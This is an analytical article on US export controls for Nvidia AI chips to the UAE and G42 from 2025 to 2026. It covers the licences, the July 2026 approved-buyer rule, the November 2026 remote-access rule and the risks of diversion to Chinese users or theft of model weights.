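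If the reports were right, G42's share was 100,000 chips a year. That is twice the roughly 49,900 H100s that the diffusion rule had allowed the whole country over three years, and the new chips are more powerful. The change looks smaller for G42 when compared with the rule's other routes, because as a national validated end user it could have had about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, while three years at the reported rate comes to 300,000 newer chips. To qualify, however, it would have had to pass a demanding review, and no comparable list of conditions came out in May 2025.

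The difference was greater for American companies. Together they would have had 400,000 chips a year in the UAE, with no published equivalent of the 7 per cent limit.

The figure of 500,000 was a ceiling, and each shipment still needed a licence. Even at the full rate, filling the campus would have taken five years. The Department of Commerce later approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips for G42 in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

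Accounts also differed on who would control the computing power. Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. According to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, he wrote on X that the United States would authorise an advanced data centre in the UAE only if it worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. He named Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples. A person familiar with the UAE's plans told The National (2025) that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need". The statements are compatible if G42 counted as an approved provider, but each government could tell its own public that the deal gave its companies control.

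### The missing safeguards

Critics objected that they could not tell how the chips would be protected. Axios reported that it was unclear who could use the chips and for what. Just Security listed other unknowns: how much say the US government would keep over the chips' use, what security information it would receive, who could access the chips remotely, and what penalties it could impose for violations. It was also unclear who would own the cluster. Just Security warned that if G42 owned all of it and American companies only rented their share, officials might fear that a single national project would one day take over every chip on the site.

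The same analysis raised the problem of leverage over time. If the UAE broke its promises, Washington could restrict further licences. But the UAE could stop its payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or, in an extreme case, try to seize the chips.

Some critics cared more about where American companies would build. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic minority leader, wrote that the deal "could undermine building the AI future in America". Just Security argued that this concern would matter even if the chips were safe, because companies that can build quickly in the Gulf will push less for the permits and power supplies they need at home.

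Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggested conditions that the administration could still demand. The Abu Dhabi government's online services platform, TAMM, ran on the cloud of Tencent, a Chinese company. Washington could ask Gulf governments to move such systems to American providers, and ask companies that received advanced chips to stop relying on Chinese suppliers. The request to governments would have applied to the Emirati state itself, which the 2024 promises about G42 did not.

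Lutnick replied that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees". James Hewitt, a spokesman for the National Security Council, told Axios that the administration was committed to keeping the most advanced technology away from adversaries. Neither described the guarantees. Sacks said that diversion to China was a legitimate concern but "easily addressed with a security agreement and a 'trust but verify' approach". He added that AI servers are too large to smuggle in a briefcase like diamonds. The National (2025) reported that he told an audience in July, "I know that our Gulf state partners will honour our security agreement."

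The argument about size partly answers the concern about smuggling, but it does not address remote access. Even on smuggling, a source had told Reuters that February about organised smuggling of AI chips to China from countries including the UAE. Outsiders also could not assess how "trust but verify" would work, because the Trump administration had not published a method of verification. The Biden administration's 2024 programme for data centres had at least set out its inspections and six-monthly reports in a public rule.

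On X, Sacks also proposed a simpler test of the deals, quoted in The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*: "does China wish it had made these deals? Yes of course it does." China probably would have liked to sell the UAE half a million chips a year. But that would be true whether the deals had good safeguards or none, so it can't settle an argument about safeguards. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* said the deals might turn out to be good ones, with security arrangements strong enough to last, but that the public case for them "actively makes the situation seem worse".

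The licence requirement gave the Trump administration a better defence than the ones it used most. The UAE still needed licences, so the May agreement did not by itself send any advanced chips to Abu Dhabi. BIS could write security conditions into each licence and refuse the next one if a buyer broke them. Secrecy was not new either, since Microsoft and G42 had never published their 2024 assurance agreement. However, the Biden administration had been asking for trust over the equivalent of 21,500 older chips, and a mistake with 500,000 chips a year would be much harder to correct.

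The deal had divided Trump's officials, according to Just Security. Those most worried about China thought the deal was too large, too fast and too lenient, while those closer to the technology industry thought China was ready to step in if Washington held back. The first group had lost the argument in May, but Just Security expected that these officials might still use the licensing process to delay approvals, add monitoring conditions or limit foreign companies' role.

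## Treating the UAE as an ally: from licences to licence-free supply, 2025 to 2026

Every shipment under the May 2025 agreement still needed a licence, so Trump officials who thought the deal too lenient could slow it down. According to *G42 (company)*, an online encyclopaedia article, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 16 July 2025 that some of these officials were holding up the final terms and proposing to cut off G42's direct access to chips. G42 waited six months for its first licence from the Trump administration, and the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery nearly six months after that. Two months later, in July 2026, the administration let G42 buy chips without a licence.

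### The licences of October and November 2025

Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives flew to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to negotiate with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In October the US approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for some American companies, such as Oracle. Bloomberg reported that the deals were worth billions of dollars and that the UAE had agreed to invest in the US in return. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* added that G42 would get a fifth of the chips in future. The 500,000 chips for the Gulf in that article's headline were the yearly ceiling Reuters had reported in May, not the number licensed in October.

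Leaving G42 out was consistent with Lutnick's position that approved American companies would run the data centres. G42 said it could safely own the chips as well as house them, and a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security to "meet and exceed license conditions". But G42's precautions already matched industry standards, so it had few improvements left to offer.

Security may not have been the main obstacle to the licences, so better encryption might not have helped. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst in New York, suggested that the administration had "bandwidth issues". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

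On 19 November the Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, among the latest chips in Nvidia's Blackwell series. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing the requirements with the companies, so some details may have been unsettled when it announced the approvals. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what they had to do.

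The November licence let an Emirati company, G42, own tens of thousands of advanced chips, whereas a month earlier the administration had allowed sales only to American companies in the UAE. G42's statement described a move "from planning to deployment" (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). Talal Al Kaissi, the executive who handled much of the negotiation, was less satisfied, and told Semafor that the Abu Dhabi campus was "going to require a lot more" chips (*Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025).

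In February 2026 G42 offered the US government more oversight. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, on the company's plan to use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". Helberg told a House committee that American policymakers would be able to see whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. He described the scheme as voluntary.

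The first chips did not arrive until May. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, announced their arrival on 8 May and said more would follow, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many. Humain, which got its approval on the same day as G42, had received at least some of its chips in December 2025, so Nvidia's production can't fully explain the delay. The war with Iran, which began in February, disrupted Gulf ports and may explain part of it.

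### What BIS changed in July 2026

BIS issued a rule for the UAE that took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, added it to A:5, and set up a list of buyers in the UAE who could receive AI chips without a licence.

The removal from D:3 and D:4 mostly affects other goods. Exporters can use more licence exceptions for items the US controls because of missiles or chemical and biological weapons. American companies and citizens can also support Emirati drone and rocket programmes that the missile listing had restricted. The goods stay on the control list, so exporters still need a licence or an applicable exception to ship a missile part.

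Membership of A:5 makes a country eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception. STA lets exporters send many sensitive goods to trusted countries without a licence, including some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power, if they meet its conditions and keep records. In the UAE, only buyers whom BIS has approved for STA can receive goods this way. Even with this limit, the UAE has an advantage over Israel and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is in A:5, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

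BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips for the UAE as a whole but exempted the buyers on the new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The same list shows who may use STA.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
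| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | No | No | BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably |
| Everyone else | No | No | Can ask BIS for approval |

The company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list, so G42 can't buy chips and pass them to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. Distributors and other middlemen do not have to be listed.

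The exclusion of state-owned companies applies to many of the UAE's largest businesses. For example, e&, the telecoms company that signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2024, does not qualify as part of the government. The armed forces do qualify, so they can now buy advanced chips themselves. Under the 2024 assurance agreement, G42 needed Microsoft's permission to share its technology with a military.

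BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries, but for G42 it named only G42 Cloud Technology, Core42 and the parent company. On a plain reading, other G42 subsidiaries still need licences. That may not matter much in practice, because G42 can have the chips delivered to one of the companies BIS named.

BIS left MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, off the list but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this statement is in the explanation preceding the regulation, not in the regulation itself, so MGX's suppliers must still apply each time. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) describes it as a sign that BIS might favour other Emirati companies in the same informal way.

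The promise drew immediate criticism because MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

### How a company joins the list

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the company's compliance record and ability to follow the rules, but has not specified what evidence an applicant must provide.

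This procedure gives the Pentagon less power than ordinary licensing does, because the new rule does not mention the Department of Defense in connection with the list. Pentagon officials, some of whom had doubted G42's break with China, now have no formal say over whether G42 or any other Emirati company gets licence-free access. The national security adviser could still ask for their views.

BIS warned that being on the list does not override the EAR's restrictions on particular uses and users, such as Chinese military intelligence.

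### Is the whole country licence-free?

Some newspapers reported the rule as if it had freed all chip sales to the UAE. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) is wrong because there had been no ban and because most Emirati companies still need a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs complained about such coverage within days. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, correctly reported for Reuters that the change covers only the government and approved companies.

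The rule probably freed most of the UAE's AI chip trade from licensing, measured by number of chips, because the buyers on its list include the companies most likely to place very large orders. Among them are G42, which is building the 5-gigawatt campus, and several of its American partners. Morgan Lewis's correction that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of AI chips to the UAE is true for nearly all companies, whose position is unchanged, but it can mislead readers about the volume of trade.

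BIS's paperwork estimate is consistent with this. BIS expected the whole rule to save about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### The government's reasons

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. In the rule itself, BIS also gave commercial reasons. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

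The UAE already had the defence title when the Biden administration put it in the middle tier. Washington later gave the title more weight, evidently in part because of the war.

BIS also called the UAE a "regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and noted that a BIS export control officer in the country works with the Emirati authorities to monitor shipments. If that is right, the UAE has improved a great deal, since it had no law on strategic trade until 2007. But BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions, and it did not rely on Emirati controls for chips. If it had trusted them fully, it could have let any company in the UAE buy chips without a licence, as companies in most other A:5 countries can.

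BIS said the new access would not hold back data centre construction in the United States. The UAE had "reaffirmed" its May 2025 promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. The rule does not make G42's approval conditional on that investment, though BIS could consider the investment when the approval comes up for renewal.

### The critics and Core42's reply

Chris McGuire, who led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports, objected that the rule would worsen a severe chip shortage and slow American AI development. Il Foglio also quoted him as predicting that the UAE would become a rival to the United States in computing and "a back door for China". Matching investments do not ease the shortage, because they pay for buildings and power in America but do not produce more chips. His point about the shortage is weaker for chips that American companies install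 in the UAE, since those companies keep the computing power.

Just Security made the fullest case against the rule. It wrote that G42 could now buy "millions of AI chips" without the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. Those conditions, which came from licences that G42 no longer needs, had limited Chinese customers' remote access to data centres in the UAE. Just Security also expected the US government to be less able to protect the most valuable AI models from theft once companies ran them in the Gulf. In November 2026 BIS brought in a separate rule on remote access by Chinese companies.

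They also asked what Washington had received in return, since the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The public evidence supports this criticism. The reaffirmed investment pledge was more than a year old, and G42 had announced its tracking scheme in February, five months before the rule. The UAE may have promised more in private, as it evidently did in May 2025, but outsiders can't credit either government for terms they haven't seen.

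The law now allows G42 to buy millions of chips, but it is unlikely to buy that many soon. Just Security itself doubted that the UAE could make full use of the rule. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security calculated that a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year would probably make building in the UAE less profitable than building in the United States.

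Talal Al Kaissi, by then chief executive of Core42, rejected commentary on the rule as "inaccurate". Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported the company's view that the upgrade would improve security. This view has some merit. G42 has a strong reason to behave well until April 2027, when BIS can let its approval lapse, and its tracking scheme would give American officials more information than they get about most foreign data centres. But the rule does not require G42 to keep the scheme running, whereas a licence condition would have bound the company even if it no longer wanted to cooperate.

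Other countries will probably ask for the same treatment. Just Security expected requests from Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, and Morgan Lewis told its clients to treat the UAE rule as the template. The administration had no general policy to offer these countries instead. On 14 July, the day the rule was published, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule, though it would work on other rules.

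### Comparing the quantities

The figures are hard to compare because the chips changed. The diffusion rule capped the UAE at 790 million TPP (BIS's measure of computing power), the November 2025 licence covered 35,000 GB300s, and the May 2025 reports mentioned 500,000 advanced chips a year without specifying a model.

Converting them to TPP requires some assumptions. Suppose that a GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which is roughly the speed Nvidia advertises without sparsity. As with the H100, the speed needs no further doubling:

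15,000 × 4 = 60,000

One GB300 then has about 3.8 times the H100's TPP of 15,832. Suppose also that all of the reported 500,000 chips a year were GB300s.

| Quantity | Chips | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule's allocation for the whole UAE, 2025 to 2027 | Any model | 790 million | About 49,900 |
| G42's licence of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 2.1 billion | Up to about 133,000 |
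| G42's reported share of the yearly ceiling | 100,000 | 6 billion | About 379,000 |
| Reported ceiling for the whole UAE, one year | 500,000 | 30 billion | About 1.9 million |
| Reported ceiling for the whole UAE, three years | 1.5 million | 90 billion | About 5.7 million |

The November licence gave one Emirati company about 2.7 times as much computing power as the diffusion rule's basic allocation had allowed the entire country over three years. The reported ceiling was about 114 times that allocation over the same length of time. Gulf officials and analysts treated the licence as modest, and it was modest compared with the campus.

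TPP overstates the advantage of newer chips for training, because much of that advantage comes from very fast calculations with 4-bit numbers, and developers often train models with longer ones. With 16-bit numbers, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. By that measure, the November licence would be equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, still well above the old allocation.

There is also some doubt about what Commerce counted as a chip. Nvidia's GB300 is a module that holds two of these AI chips and a general-purpose processor. Commerce wrote "chips", and most analysts have taken the figure to mean 35,000 AI chips. If Commerce was counting modules, G42's licence was twice as large as the table shows.

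The Middle East Institute's memo estimates roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, so 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. Just Security estimates 100 megawatts. Both figures are well below the 200 megawatts that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, expected the first deliveries to bring online. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reported that the first phase would probably use 100,000 Nvidia chips, which matches 200 megawatts at the Institute's rate. The American partners may have been expected to supply the rest under their own licences, or Commerce may have been counting modules rather than individual chips.

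### Announced, licensed and delivered

In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus but did not specify a number of chips. The reported figure of 500,000 a year was not guaranteed, since G42 still had no licence in October. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, published in May by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, had called it a "guaranteed import quota".

G42's licences covered at most 35,000 chips before July 2026. The American companies had licences too, but their size is less clear. Only the first batch of G42's chips had arrived when the rule came out, according to Just Security, and nobody had published the number delivered.

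The dates for the campus have also been vague. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the campus will have its first 500 megawatts in 2026. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that 200 megawatts were still expected that year.

The July rule will make it harder for the public to track how many chips have gone to Abu Dhabi. A licence sets a maximum quantity, which the US government can announce, as it did in November 2025. G42 now has no maximum, so the public will depend on the companies and the two governments to disclose the totals.

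### G42's search for American owners

G42's approval lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027. BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that Americans would own most of G42, according to Just Security.

BIS did not define "US company". The term could mean a company with mostly American shareholders, one with its headquarters in the United States, or both. BIS has usually looked at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it described the eight American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered". By that test, G42 could sell most of its shares to Americans and still not qualify if it kept its headquarters in Abu Dhabi.

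Within days of the rule, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported exploratory talks about a majority stake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 could bring in an American majority shareholder or set up a new company in the United States, but had made no final decision. A representative declined to comment on confidential discussions.

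G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Selling a majority stake would be a much bigger step for a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. It would give Washington more legal power over G42's management, but the data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati authority.

American ownership would not guarantee G42 permanent approval under the rule, although TNW argued that it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing and that it turns a licence into "a property right". G42's approval ends on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS would apparently have to act even if G42 had become American by then. American companies do not qualify automatically; BIS named the eight on the list and can amend it later. G42 could also stay Emirati and apply for a new approval under the 30-day procedure.

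BIS does not appear to have added any company to the list or extended G42's approval by early December 2026. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), Mohammed Soliman said the chip deals with G42 and Humain "sit on government-to-government agreements", and he did not expect upheaval at Nvidia to threaten them. Congress could create greater uncertainty. In November the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged it to pass several bills on chip controls, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. If BIS takes no further action before 6 April 2027, Nvidia will again need a licence for every sale to G42.

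## Whether chips in the UAE can be kept from Chinese users

Those who wanted to restrict chip sales to the UAE and those who wanted to allow them disagreed first about China. They argued about three risks: diversion of the chips, remote access by Chinese companies, and theft of what the data centre holds. For example, a spy or a dishonest employee could copy the weights of an American company's AI model, which are all a thief needs to run it.

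These risks require different defences. Customs checks can stop chips from being smuggled but not from being rented remotely, and a ban on Chinese customers doesn't prevent spying by staff. Most of the policies since 2023 dealt much better with one risk than with the others.

| Policy | Diversion | Remote access | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | Licence before sale | No general limit | Nothing specific |
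| 2024 arrangements | Stock reports and inspections for validated operators | Microsoft's licence reportedly kept out Chinese users | Security standards agreed by Microsoft and G42 |
| January 2025 diffusion rule, dropped that May | National cap; location checks for validated operators | Cap limited the computing power at risk | Licence for advanced closed weights; limits on where to store them |
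| May 2025 guidance | Warning signs for exporters | Licence if the supplier knew of certain military uses | Nothing specific |
| G42's November 2025 licence | Unpublished conditions | Limits on Chinese use, according to Just Security | Unpublished conditions |
| July 2026 rule | Licence for unlisted buyers | Approved buyers no longer needed licences, or their conditions | Nothing specific |
| November 2026 rule | New licence requirement for five other countries | Licence for large-scale service to Chinese companies | Removed the 2025 control on weights |

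### Chips shipped on to China

There is little public evidence that anyone has smuggled AI chips through the UAE. The main evidence is an unnamed source's allegation to Reuters in February 2025, which doesn't establish how many chips went through Dubai or who moved them. The country's history as a transit point for nuclear goods makes the allegation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

American officials still find Emirati links in illicit trade. In October 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named 26 organisations and three addresses. Of these 29 entries, 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the UAE. But the Entity List covers every kind of controlled good, so the single Emirati entry is not evidence about AI chips.

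Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described a dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences. Confusion over the abandoned diffusion rule had created this loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) closed it for new sales in its guidance of 31 May, but did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop existing work that otherwise complied with the rules.

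This trick would have been harder in the UAE, where every buyer still needed a licence whatever the exporter believed about the diffusion rule.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion in November 2026, it left out the UAE. That is mildly reassuring, but most Emirati buyers already needed a licence, so BIS had less reason to add the country. The new terms for the five countries are also stricter than the UAE's in one respect, because companies with an American parent can receive chips there without a licence only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS mentioned no such requirements when it explained the July rule, which freed eight American companies from licensing in the UAE.

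Diversion is the easiest of these risks to check. An inspector can compare Nvidia's records of the chips it shipped to each buyer with the serial numbers of the chips in the buyer's building. BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE who could take part. If several unannounced counts matched the shipping records, it would be hard to keep arguing that G42 was sending chips to China. Neither government has published a count. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the big campuses, because a smuggler would probably prefer to use a small, unmonitored trading company.

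### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

Remote access was mostly legal until November 2026. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore generally rent one in another country. The main exceptions were for certain military uses and for data centres whose export licences forbade such rentals.

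Chinese companies clearly did use foreign data centres. BIS cited credible reports of this in October 2023, and in November 2026 it required data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale to get a licence within 90 days. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal. But none of this shows that a Chinese customer used a data centre in the UAE.

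The UAE may have been a relatively difficult place for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. Microsoft's 2024 licence reportedly barred them from using its chips there. Most of Malaysia's chips needed no export licence, so Washington had no licence to attach such a condition to. The UAE's advantage depended on licensing, which the July 2026 rule ended for the largest buyers.

### The case for confidence and its gaps

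Supporters of the sales have argued that AI servers are too large to go missing, that American companies will run most of them, and that G42 has the controls to run the rest safely.

Nvidia's newest chips are hard to remove from a data center unnoticed. They come in heavy racks that need special power and cooling, and a buyer who has promised to keep thousands of them in one building will struggle to explain why some are missing. But a physical inspection can't show who is using the chips that remain, because a rack rented by a Chinese company looks exactly like one rented by an Abu Dhabi hospital. To tell them apart, the inspector needs the operator's contracts, login records, and enough information about each customer to trace its owners. A Chinese company could still rent through a front company in a third country.

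CEPA quotes David Sacks's assurance that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute" in the UAE. Those companies have a lot to lose from breaking US law, and American prosecutors can reach them easily. But before November 2026, US law generally let them rent chips to Chinese customers, so American ownership alone did not keep Chinese users out. It also does not cover the fifth of the chips reportedly meant for G42.

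The argument about G42 is the most interesting because it at least addresses who uses the chips. According to Morgan Lewis, certain Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet the American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion attached to their earlier licences. The firm expects these systems to influence what Washington asks of other companies in the region. G42's tracking scheme goes further by also verifying users. If it works as described, it would show who is using the chips, which counting racks can't.

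But the scheme is voluntary, and G42 has not published what it records, who receives an alert or how quickly, so outsiders can't judge whether the system would catch a customer who lied about its owners. By contrast, BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use rigorous "Know Your Customer" checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS announced no equivalent condition when it approved G42 in July, so on paper a buyer in China licensed under the January policy has a clearer duty to screen remote users than G42 has under its approval.

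### What still bound G42 after July 2026

Just Security was right that the July rule ended the licence conditions on Chinese remote access, but G42 was not free of American law.

G42 still needed a licence to transfer chips to a Chinese company, even one with an office in Dubai. In its July rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS also kept the restrictions on uses and users in Part 744 of the EAR in force for approved buyers. General Prohibition 10 still barred Nvidia from knowingly servicing any chip involved in a violation by G42.

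The July rule probably did not stop Chinese customers from renting computing power remotely, even though it required every "end user" of a licence-free chip to be on the approved list. If renting out computing power was not an export, as BIS had held since 2009, a remote customer was not receiving the chip and did not need to be on the list. General Prohibition 10 would not have stopped them either, because it depends on a violation, and renting to an ordinary Chinese business was not one.

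From 10 July to 19 November, G42 could apparently have rented large numbers of licence-free chips to Chinese companies for commercial work without breaking US export rules. Just Security did not allege that it had. G42 also had strong reasons not to, including its 2024 agreement with Microsoft, which requires checks on customers, and an approval that expires in April 2027. But critics had wanted a legal prohibition rather than a private contract and a commercial incentive.

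### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The November rule was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

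A new section of the Export Administration Regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China (including Macau) or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide licence applications case by case.

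The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on this scale later, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions".

#### Does it reach the UAE?

The rule almost certainly covers data centres in the UAE. BIS's text applies to data centres "wherever located", and the test is where the customer has its headquarters. A summary in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead says the rule covers data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", which would exclude the UAE. The UAE's absence from the list of five risky countries doesn't matter here, because that list belongs to a separate licence requirement.

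G42's approval doesn't exempt it either, because the new section is in Part 744, and BIS wrote in July that approval does not override that part. Together, the two rules mean that G42, Microsoft and even the UAE government need a licence before they use licence-free chips to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. This is an inference, but it is hard to see another reading.

#### How much it restored

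The rule restored the most important of the lapsed limits and left out a good deal of the rest. The threshold for a "significant volume" is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. With an H100 at 15,832 TPP and a GB300 at about 60,000, that gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Two hundred GB300s is about 0.6 per cent of the 35,000 that G42 could buy under its November 2025 licence, and far too few to train a leading model. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for the most advanced models. If the rule works, a Chinese developer can't do its main training runs in Abu Dhabi without American permission.

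The new rule still lets a Chinese company rent up to 200 of the latest chips, whereas Microsoft's reported licence conditions shut out Chinese organisations' staff altogether. An operator must count chips together if they are at sites networked to work as one, but may be able to count unconnected sites separately. This matters more for running a finished model, which a company can spread over several sites, than for training one, which needs many chips working closely together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

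The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which pick videos or products for users, may be a bigger gap. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same security threat, but the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and ByteDance does both kinds of work. An operator that rents chips to such a company has to find out what the customer is running on them, which is harder than finding out who the customer is.

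The rule also did not restore the security and reporting conditions in G42's old licence. BIS therefore depends heavily on G42 to notice and report its own problems. CEPA described BIS in 2025 as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped, and checking customer records in foreign data centres takes time and skill.

BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules. The UAE could lose the ally's status it gained in July. That would be a serious penalty, but the threat is less convincing because the administration has just praised the UAE for its help in a war and would need very good evidence before punishing it over a cloud contract.

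Evidence about who uses the chips would have to come from the operators' records. An independent auditor would need a list of every large customer, its ultimate parent and the computing power it used, along with the same information from any reseller. The Biden administration asked for much of this every six months under its validated end user programme. If G42 gave American officials a similar report and let them test it, for example by having a Chinese customer hide its identity and try to rent chips, that could settle most of the argument about remote access. The public would still have to trust G42 and the officials unless they published the results.

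### Stolen models and leaked know-how

The November rule, by contrast, removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights. This made little difference, because the administration had abandoned the diffusion rule long before. An export control also does little to prevent theft, because thieves ignore licence requirements. The useful part of the 2025 policy was the limit on where companies could lawfully keep the weights.

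Without that limit, the security of an American model in Abu Dhabi depends mainly on the company that deploys it. American developers have strong reasons to protect their weights, and the July rule helps them a little by letting approved American companies import security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras without a licence. But Just Security argued that the US government now has less visibility into Emirati sites and less legal authority over them, which would make it harder to prevent or respond to theft. An earlier Just Security analysis suggested that companies might worry about espionage if they shared one large campus.

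Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", in which American law would govern the data in a foreign data centre. This would give American courts and investigators clearer powers after a theft, but it would not stop an employee from copying data onto a USB stick. Neither government has announced one for the Abu Dhabi campus.

The most serious allegation reported about G42 is that it provided US technological know-how that helped improve China's missiles. According to Just Security, members of Congress also repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China. If the missile allegation is true, it weakens the case for relying on G42's own controls, because the company itself would have passed on sensitive technology. But the public has seen only descriptions of the intelligence, and G42 has denied any connection with China's military industries.

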